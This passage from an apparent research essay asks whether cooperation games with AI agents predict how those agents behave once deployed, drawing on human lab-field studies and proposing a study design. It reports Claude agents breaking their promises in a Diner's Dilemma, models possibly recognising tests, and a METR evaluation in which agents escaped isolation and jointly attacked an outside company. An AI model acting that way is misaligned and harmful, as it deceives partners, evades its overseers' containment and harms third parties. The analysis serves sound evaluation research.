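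Testers must also choose a sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Affonso used 1.0 throughout, so we can't tell from his data how much the setting matters. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which makes a test look reliable even though a small change to the prompt might reverse that answer. Reruns should include several wordings as well as several samples, particularly since stories and labels can change cooperation so much.

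Cooperation scores can differ between versions of a model, because an update changes the agent. GPT-5.3 cooperated 23.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 48.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%. All four faced the same set of programmed strategies, and the margins of error don't overlap within either pair. Testers should therefore report the exact version with each score and run the games again after an update.

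### Bad tests or no single trait?

If reliable games still rank agents differently after a correction for ability, one or more of them may be a bad test. A game may reward skill with its format, or count moves that help nobody as cooperative. The games may also all be valid, and cooperativeness may not be a single trait. An agent might consistently share fish in one game, break promises in another and bargain hard in a third.

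Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in practically every first round of the battery's cooperation games, which include a Diner's Dilemma. In Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent promised to order the cheap dish in the first round and then ordered the expensive one. That game had different payoffs, and its agents could make announcements and were told to maximise their own payout. It is therefore hard to tell whether one of the set-ups distorts the model's disposition or the model has no general disposition to share a bill fairly.

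A tester can predict which games should rank agents alike, to help tell whether rankings differ because behaviour depends on the situation or because the tests are bad. For example, if some agents cooperate only when others can punish them, games without punishment should rank agents similarly, even if games with punishment rank them differently. Finding that pattern in new games would support the view that behaviour depends on the situation. If even closely matched games produce different rankings, bad tests are the likelier explanation.

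A combined score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single trait. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies and which adds up five signs that need not rise and fall together. A cooperation score could work the same way, but it would then depend on which games the tester included and how much weight each one had. A battery in which four of ten games are Prisoner's Dilemmas would suit tests of an agent whose work resembles that game, but might be a poor guide to how an agent would manage a shared budget.

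## Whether play in a game predicts conduct in deployment

Several games may rank agents in the same order and still fail to predict how those agents behave in deployment. To test whether they do, researchers need to measure the same agents both in a game and in deployment. Economists have made such comparisons with people for about 25 years, and their results are a good guide to what can go wrong with AI.

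### Doubts about laboratory games

In 2007, the economists Steven Levitt and John List gave several reasons why people might behave differently in an experiment than outside it. *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez, 2015) summarises six of them, most of which have a counterpart for AI agents.

| Doubt about experiments with people | Counterpart for an AI agent |
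|---|---|
| Experimenters are watching | The model may recognise a test |
| Choices are unlikely to stay anonymous | The tester records every move |
| Context matters, and experimenters can't fully control it | Deployed agents have other prompts, tools and memories |
| The stakes differ from those in real life | The agent plays for points instead of a customer's money |
| Participants differ from the people in the real situation | The tested version may lack the deployed agent's instructions |
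| The experiment limits the choices and the time | A deployed agent can do things that no designer put on the list of moves |

The limited choice of moves in a game may be its most important difference from deployment. An agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma can only cooperate or defect, but an agent that buys supplies for a company can also ask its user for advice, propose different terms or look for a weakness in the seller's software. On the other hand, an AI developer can test exactly the same model that it deploys, while economists often have to generalise from students to everyone else.

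### Fishermen on and off the water

Fishermen are good subjects for this research because many of them share a real resource that they can exhaust. Fehr and Leibbrandt (2011), in *A field study on cooperativeness and impatience*, studied men who got most or all of their income from fishing grounds open to everyone. Those who were more cooperative in laboratory experiments exploited the grounds less. For example, they tended to use nets with a wider mesh, which lets small fish escape.

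The more patient fishermen also exploited the grounds less, and patience was a separate trait from cooperativeness. This fits the lake game described earlier, in which a selfish fisher who cares about next year's catch behaves just like a generous one. To predict how an agent will treat a shared resource, a tester should probably measure both traits.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also count a 2010 study by Rustagi and colleagues, on groups that manage forests in Ethiopia, among the positive results. Cavalcanti and Leibbrandt (2017) found that fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game said they were more likely to denounce free-riders. This evidence is weaker because it compares play with what people say about themselves.

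Gneezy et al. (2016) compared a society that fishes at sea, where the catch depends on the whole crew's effort, with one that fishes on a lake, where fishermen don't need this kind of teamwork. The sea fishermen trusted other players more, contributed more in the public goods game and gave more to a charity outside their own society. The researchers had expected this because they thought working together at sea creates a stronger norm of cooperation. If they are right, the games measured habits that people had learned at work.

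Stoop, Noussair and van Soest (2010), in *From the lab to the field*, got a very different result at a trout pond in the Netherlands. Customers fished in groups of four for six 40-minute periods, without knowing who else was in their group. Each man could catch up to two trout per period and take them home. If he caught fewer than two, each of the other three received €2 for every fish he was short.

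A trout cost at most €4 in local shops, so catching one gave a man a cheap fish and some fun, but it cost the others €6. If nobody had caught anything, each would have gone home with €72. The researchers estimated that a whole session of unrestrained fishing was worth at most €60.50 to a customer, and thought the true value was much lower.

The fishermen didn't cooperate at all. From the first period on, they fished as hard and caught as much as men in control sessions without the payments. The men in the paid sessions still earned an average of €49.60, or 69% of the maximum, because they didn't catch many fish. Without the control sessions, an observer might have mistaken those earnings for a sign of restraint.

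Four more experiments narrowed down the cause. In the laboratory, the fishermen cooperated more than students, and they cooperated more in a natural setting than in the laboratory. They did not cooperate when it meant giving up real fishing, whether the reward for the group was money or more chances to fish. Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2011) later let people at a fishing facility punish and reward each other. This typically increases cooperation in laboratory games, but it did not increase cooperation there.

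People who have come to fish may not want to stop. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might share points readily in a game, yet refuse to give up computing time it needs to finish its own work.

### Seven games and five requests

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez ran a much broader comparison with 363 people in London, who came to the laboratory three times in one week. On the second visit, they played seven games once each, including a public goods game, trust games and dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide £10 with another. As each participant left after the third visit, a research assistant asked for one of five things: help with carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory itself.

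The games agreed with each other fairly well, since two-thirds of the correlations between decisions in them were statistically significant. But of 48 correlations between the games and behaviour outside, only one was significant. If none of the games had any connection with the requests, chance alone would produce about two. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* gives the count as one in 40, and none after correction for the number of tests. (The 48 include a combined measure of the three kinds of donation, which may explain the difference.)

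So games can rank the same people similarly, and thus pass the check described in the previous section, but still fail to predict what those people do outside the games.

Only 44 to 73 people faced each request, so the study could easily have missed a weak correlation. With 50 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about one time in six. The combined donation measure is more informative because it covers 180 people, enough for a correlation of about 0.15 to be significant. No game's correlation with donations reached that level, so a strong connection is unlikely, but a weak one is possible.

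The published version of the study, from 2019, also reviewed earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that 39.7% of the lab–field correlations in that review were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. A correlation of 0.14 means that the game accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour outside it. The true average may be lower, because researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones.

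### Making the game more like the situation

Wang and Navarro-Martinez then tried to improve the prediction. Participants in Barcelona played a game for €5, returned a few days later for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. As they left across a university square, a woman with a collection bucket asked them to donate to a charity. The researchers used four versions of the game, each with one more feature of that encounter than the last.

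| Version of the game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Divide €5 with another participant | 0.21 |
| Divide €5 with a charity | About 0.18 |
| Earn the €5 first by typing, then divide it with a charity | About 0.58 |
| Earn the money, then meet a woman with a bucket at the laboratory door | 0.65 |

Most of the improvement came when people had to earn the money. Participants who gave nothing in the square had given an average of €1.96 to charity when the experimenters provided the money. Points in a game are an extreme form of free money, so a model's generosity with them may poorly predict how it handles a budget it needs for its task.

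The last version closely resembled the encounter in the square, so it unsurprisingly predicted donations well. None of the added features helped predict whether the same people later clicked on an email about volunteering. Testers can apparently improve their predictions about a particular situation by making the game resemble it, but this may not improve their predictions about other situations. The approach is therefore more useful to a company that knows what job its agent will do than to the developer of a general model.

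The human studies disagree partly because some games were more similar than others to the behaviour they were compared with. Fehr and Leibbrandt compared behaviour in the laboratory with how people treated a commons they lived from, whereas Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared behaviour in general-purpose games with responses to requests to carry boxes. But similar payoffs are not enough, because the trout pond had the payoffs of a social dilemma and the fishermen still behaved differently there than in the laboratory.

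The studies also differed in what they measured. Stoop and colleagues measured the average level of cooperation, while most of the other studies tested whether the individuals or groups that cooperated more in the game also cooperated more outside it. Suppose three models cooperate 90%, 60% and 30% of the time in a game, and 30%, 20% and 10% of the time in deployment. The correlation is perfect, so the game would help a customer choose between the models, but it would badly mislead a developer deciding whether the best of them was cooperative enough to release.

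Researchers also had not agreed on which behaviour each game should predict. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found 34 that named a real setting. Those papers mentioned 46 settings, including taxation, sibling rivalry and the choice of tattoos. With so many to choose from, researchers can explain any correlation with an analogy, and if they find none, they can say the game was never meant to predict that behaviour, which makes false positives and selective reporting more likely.

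### Measuring properties instead

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy games with current models can't give robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real situations. Its reasons include the effects of wording and the chance that a model recognises a test. It also argues that simple games give clear results but don't resemble real situations, while complex games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.

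Another of its reasons is that language models aren't very strategic, so their "cooperation" may not reflect any intention. This reason has become less convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the last round of Affonso's games looks strategic.

The Foundation proposes measuring an agent's properties one at a time. Its list has 27 properties in five groups.

| Group | Number of properties | Example |
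|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | 5 | Does the agent want to end up better off than others? |
| Understanding itself and others | 4 | What does it assume about agents it knows nothing about? |
| Communication and commitments | 6 | Does it keep commitments even at a cost? |
| Norms | 5 | Does it tend to follow the norms it has identified? |
| Strategy | 7 | Does it actively look for Pareto improvements? |

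The last example is closest to the disposition to look for win-win outcomes. The Foundation doesn't claim that every property on the list is good or bad in itself, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where it works.

Researchers would have to find out which properties lead to good outcomes between agents, and then which agents have them. A tester can measure a single property with many small tasks, which makes it easier to vary the wording, control for reasoning ability and, at least sometimes, disguise the test. To forecast conduct from the results, researchers also have to know how the properties combine. The Foundation acknowledges that the analysis could fail if the list of properties omits or misdefines an important one.

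It therefore keeps simulated games as a way to check predictions. Suppose separate tests find that an agent cares mainly about its own score, keeps its promises, and expects strangers to cooperate half the time. In the earlier stag hunt where hare hunters get in each other's way, such an agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks its partner is at least two-thirds likely to join. Two such agents should therefore hunt hares when they can't talk, and switch to the stag once they can exchange promises they both believe. If they hunt the stag without talking, one of the measurements is wrong or the list is missing something.

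Using a game to test whether certain properties predict behaviour seems better than using it to rank systems. But a correct prediction about a simulated hunt doesn't show whether the same properties predict behaviour in a real market.

### Partners who adapt after release

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's habits may not predict the results of releasing it, because people and other programs will respond to those habits. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, make this argument about AI development in general. They call an approach "solipsistic" if it treats the rest of the world as a fixed environment that doesn't react to the agent.

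In one hypothetical case, three competing reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Restaurants end up fully booked but partly empty, although every system has done what its designers asked.

The standard mathematical model of an agent assumes that each action in a given situation has fixed probabilities of leading to other situations. After release, those probabilities come to depend on the agent's own strategy, because people, organisations and other programs adapt to it. Trivedi and colleagues call the resulting difference in performance the train-test-deploy gap. They expect it to grow with capability, because an agent that exploits a pattern more thoroughly gives others more reason to change that pattern.

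The earlier bargain, in which two agents can earn 10 points each alone or 100 together, shows how the gap could undermine a cooperation test. Suppose the tested agent accepts any deal that leaves it better off. In the test, its partners always offer an equal split, so it gains 40 points each time and looks like an excellent cooperator. After release, other companies' agents discover that it accepts any such deal and offer it 11 points, so the same rule now gains it only 1.

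Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that testers can predict how others will adapt: large-scale deployment creates situations that have never existed, people may react to the prediction itself, and there are too many possible combinations of behaviour to model. These are good reasons not to expect a complete forecast, but a tester can manage with less. Letting a few partners practise against the agent before its release would probably have uncovered the 11-point offer.

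The paper recommends something like this, called "dynamic evaluation", in which the other players change their strategies in response to the agent. The designer has to decide how these players learn and check that they adapt much as real ones would. The designer must also limit how far each side models the other's model of it, specify what kind of equilibrium to look for, and make scores comparable between runs. According to Trivedi and colleagues, no existing method meets all of these requirements.

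Another objection is that competition will solve the problem, because customers will abandon agents that don't cooperate. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this requires repeated dealings between partners who can recognise each other, as well as reputation and punishment. Deployed agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and a company can retrain an agent or hide it behind another name. The objection may therefore hold for a regular supplier but not for a one-off purchase.

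### What games have that deployment lacks

Games have practical advantages. The designer knows every payoff and so can tell whether an agent missed a better deal, which is often impossible in a real negotiation. A tester can also repeat the same situation a thousand times and change a single feature. Wang and Navarro-Martinez add that evidence accumulates quickly when different research groups use the same simple games.

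Finally, a game lets researchers see what an agent does when it could ruin everyone, without causing real harm. They shouldn't have to give an agent control of a real shared power grid to learn how it would treat one. But a game is safe only if the agent stays inside the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 on a security test in which hundreds of agents exchanged messages and joined an attack on an outside company, although the test's designers had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The agents cooperated very effectively with each other, and the company they harmed wasn't taking part in the test.

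The incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't measure conduct in ordinary use. Some projects come closer to ordinary use while keeping some experimental control. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market in which agents shop on behalf of customers and sell on behalf of businesses. In Vending-Bench Arena, models run competing vending machines in a simulation. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, with real goods and customers.

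Such projects can show how a model treats rivals or customers, but to tell whether a game would have predicted that behavior, researchers also need the same models' scores in cooperation games. Neither the Cooperative AI Foundation nor Trivedi and colleagues base their case on such a comparison. They give good reasons to expect a gap between games and deployment, but they don't measure it.

### A study that could settle the question

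To make the comparison, researchers would first choose the outcomes that the game should predict. For a public goods game, the outcome might be how much of a shared computing budget an agent leaves for others. For a game with promises, it might be how often an agent delivers what it promised. The researchers should also name an outcome that the game should not predict, just as the donation games turned out not to predict responses to the email about volunteering. If a cooperation score predicts everything equally well, it probably measures general ability.

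Researchers should then register their predictions by publishing them, along with the planned analysis, before collecting any outcomes. Comparing six games with five outcomes, for example, gives 30 correlations, and one or two of these would be significant by chance even if the games predicted nothing. Registration prevents them from reporting only those one or two.

The number of models is a harder problem. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. Correcting for 30 comparisons raises the threshold to about 0.74, so it would be better to name one main prediction in advance. The next table shows roughly how many models researchers need for an 80% chance of a significant result in a single comparison.

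| True correlation | Models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.14 (the average in the human studies) | 400 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.65 (the game most like the donation in the square) | 16 |

These figures assume that the models are unrelated, so several versions from one company count for less. There may never be 400 suitable models. In that case, no study of this kind could detect a connection as weak as the human average, though one that weak would be of little use to a developer.

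Even a statistically significant correlation from 15 models would be imprecise. An observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.85, so play in the game might account for less than 2% of the variation in conduct or more than 70%. With 60 models, the interval would narrow to about 0.41 to 0.74. A weak correlation from 15 models would not prove that games are useless either, because an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation of 0.7.

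Measurement noise weakens the observed correlation between play and conduct. If game scores and deployment outcomes each have a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.65 would appear as about 0.46, which isn't statistically significant with 15 models. Researchers therefore need several games, many runs of each and many jobs per model.

Researchers should assign jobs to models at random. Otherwise, careful companies might prefer one model and aggressive companies another, and the models' conduct would partly reflect their users. Each model should have the same instructions and tools. The people who score the outcomes should not see the models' names or game scores, since someone who expects a model to be selfish may read an ambiguous message as selfish. They should also record harm to people outside the deal.

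The game should also predict conduct better than a simpler measure does. Suppose the game score correlates with good conduct at 0.4, but a test of general ability correlates at 0.7 with the game score and at 0.5 with good conduct. After controlling for ability, the correlation between the game score and conduct falls to about 0.08, so a developer could use the ability test instead.

To check for the adaptation that Trivedi and colleagues describe, researchers can measure conduct soon after release and again some months later. If play in the game predicts the first measurement but not the second, and the models haven't changed, others have probably learned how to deal with the agents. A developer would then need to repeat the tests with partners that behave as those others now do.

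A study like this would work for common behaviour, such as keeping delivery promises, but not for rare disasters. Suppose an agent joins a harmful coalition in one job out of 10,000, and each model does 1,000 jobs. The chance of seeing this in any given model is only about one in ten. Across all 15 models, the researchers should expect one or two cases, which is too few to show which models are prone to it.
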